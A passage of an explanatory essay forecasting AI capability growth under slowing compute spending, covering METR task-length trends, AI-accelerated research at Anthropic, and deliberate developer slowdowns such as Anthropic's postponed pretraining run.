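Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what the pessimistic assumption means for METR's measure of task length. Their model has two parts. The length of task a model can complete depends on its effective training compute, and the growth of algorithmic efficiency depends on the growth of compute for experiments:

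growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

E is experimental compute, λ measures how much extra compute speeds up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If training and experimental compute grow together, the growth rate of task length is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of task length.

The researchers tested part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which each contain models of several sizes trained with the same methods. Task length rose roughly as a power of training compute, with an exponent of 0.454, so ten times the compute made tasks about 2.8 times as long. At that rate, if effective compute grew 15-fold a year, tasks would become 3.4 times as long each year. This is close to METR's original trend but only about half its current one. The gains also seemed to level off among the largest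 models, and the researchers don't consider two families decisive.

The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections from September 2025, under which compute grows at roughly its old rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. AI would complete tasks that take a person a month with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown. If returns to compute are levelling off, as results from the largest Llama and Qwen models tentatively suggest, even week-long tasks at 50% reliability would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

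These delays come from slower growth in compute, not from a stop in spending growth. On the other hand, the model assumes that only compute limits research. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers, halving compute growth cut progress by about 45% instead of 50%. By the same numbers, if spending on compute stayed flat but the company kept hiring, progress would continue at about 30% of its present pace instead of 20%.

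METR's newer trend brings all these dates forward. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could complete 17.4-hour tasks. A month's work is about 167 hours, so month-long tasks are a little over three doublings away. The table assumes that spending stopped growing that April.

| Case | Doubling time | Month-long tasks at 50% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Spending had kept growing | 129 days | mid-2027 |
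| Flat spending, methods keep improving | about 8 months | mid-2028 |
| Flat spending, methods in step with compute | about 22 months | early 2032 |

Progress continues even in the last row, though someone who tried each year's best model might easily mistake it for a plateau. The first row may be too optimistic. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicts that the pace will ease in 2026 or 2027 regardless of spending, for much the same reason Ord gives, which is that reinforcement learning will no longer be cheap to increase.

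The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) links a possible slowdown or plateau by 2030 to shortages of data and energy. Falling economic returns would have a similar effect if they stopped companies from buying more compute. By the accounting above, progress would then slow, but it would plateau only if methods also stopped improving.

### AI that does AI research

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on task length, predicted that limits on compute would slow progress "somewhat" and that AI would take over a substantial part of AI research once models could handle tasks tens of hours long. Models came close to that length in spring 2026, and developers have since reported large effects.

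Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, much of it written by Claude, but said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that the eightfold increase still implies researchers get more than twice as much done, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside estimate from early 2026, put the speedup in research engineering at about 1.6 times for OpenAI and Anthropic.

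METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* provides better evidence, because METR saw internal records. METR found a roughly twofold speedup, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3-fold or threefold. It credits AI with roughly 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic staff estimated in informal Slack polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. METR also warns that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

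To make up for flat spending and restore 15-fold annual growth in effective compute, this assistance would have to make methods improve 11-fold a year, slightly more than twice today's rate on a logarithmic scale. Anthropic may already have passed that rate. If its earlier progress matched Epoch AI's rates and the whole speedup came from better methods, its algorithmic efficiency would now be growing about 34-fold a year. With flat spending, Anthropic would still progress about 1.4 times as fast as it did before the speedup. If the speedup were only 1.3-fold, METR's low figure, it would progress at about 80% of its old pace.

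This calculation again assumes that methods can improve without more compute. METR saw no serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, including in compute for experiments, but it wasn't confident. It was also studying a company that had just more than quadrupled its compute spending in a year, so a shortage of compute might appear only after that growth stopped.

There is a simple reason to expect one. Suppose half the time in a research project goes to waiting for experiments, and AI speeds up only the other half, by a factor u. The whole project then speeds up by

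1 / (0.5 + 0.5/u)

If researchers' own work takes up 50% of a project's time and AI makes that work four times as fast, the whole project goes 1.6 times as fast. Making their work 12 times as fast raises this to 1.85, and the project can never go more than twice as fast. The 50% share is invented, but this kind of limit could explain how Anthropic's staff can report a twelvefold gain while its models improve only twice as fast.

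AI systems that do research also use compute. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. On a flat budget, such growth would take compute away from experiments or training. AI could compensate by choosing better experiments or learning more from small ones. Researchers have tried to measure how well labor can replace experimental compute, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

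Cunningham and colleagues also ask under what conditions AI progress could keep accelerating without growth in staff or compute. Better models speed up research, which produces better methods and, in turn, better models. They estimate that each round of improvement would be larger than the last only if a one-point gain on Epoch AI's index raised research productivity by at least 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this with Claude's recent history. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still hard to detect. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, or about 9% per point. The fourfold figure is probably too high, so the real effect is likely further below the threshold. But the effect seems to be growing, and they don't rule out that it will cross the threshold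 soon.

Below the threshold, progress on fixed inputs gradually slows because new ideas get harder to find. The estimate of half the present pace therefore fits the first few years best. After that, progress would keep slowing unless AI became a much better researcher.

### Slowing down by choice

AI progress could also slow because developers choose to slow it. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which urged AI companies to improve capabilities more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating with other developers in democratic countries, and eventually reaching some agreement that included China. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, but Trump rejected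 a slowdown.

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he wanted to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behavior matches human values and intentions). He said no specific incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety work fell short.

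Six weeks is about 12% of a year, but Anthropic would lose less than 12% of a year's progress because it can keep improving its methods in the meantime. It has also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones, and Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. At the recent pace of 18 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a developer under that rule would do its research with a model 3 to 4.5 points behind its best. By the 9% figure, its researchers would be roughly a quarter less productive, which would slow progress without stopping it.

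Another of Amodei's proposals could cause something closer to a plateau. He wants the law to block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds until safety and security improve enough.

A developer whose models had stopped improving would have a motive to call the problem a safety pause. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Amodei also made the announcement 11 days after the company's shares began trading, and they rose almost 16% that day. But Anthropic's October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes the company delayed something.

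METR's investigation makes it unlikely that the run was postponed because returns were exhausted. According to The Indian Express, the investigation continued until October 29 and covered unreleased models that finished training between July and October. METR found that progress was speeding up only weeks before the run was due to begin. This evidence isn't conclusive, because those gains may have come from reinforcement learning and Anthropic might expect less from new pretraining.

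Later evidence could distinguish the two explanations more clearly:

| What to watch | If the pause is deliberate | If returns have run out |
|---|---|---|
| The company's compute | It keeps its contracts and uses the capacity for customers, experiments and safety work | It rents out capacity or lets contracts lapse |
| Rivals that didn't pause | Their new models keep improving | Their new models disappoint too |
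| Small test runs | Loss keeps falling as the scaling law predicts | Loss falls less than predicted as runs get larger |
| The next large model | It benefits from methods developed during the pause | It hardly improves on the last one |

No single sign is conclusive. For example, a company that had paused might rent out idle chips for a few weeks, and a rival might disappoint because of its own mistakes. The results of test runs would be the most direct evidence, but developers keep them secret.

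If all the leading developers slowed down together, outsiders would have no rivals to compare them with, so they would depend even more on evaluators who could see the test runs. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to admit such evaluators, but Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company is giving them the full access an employee has, partly to protect its intellectual property.
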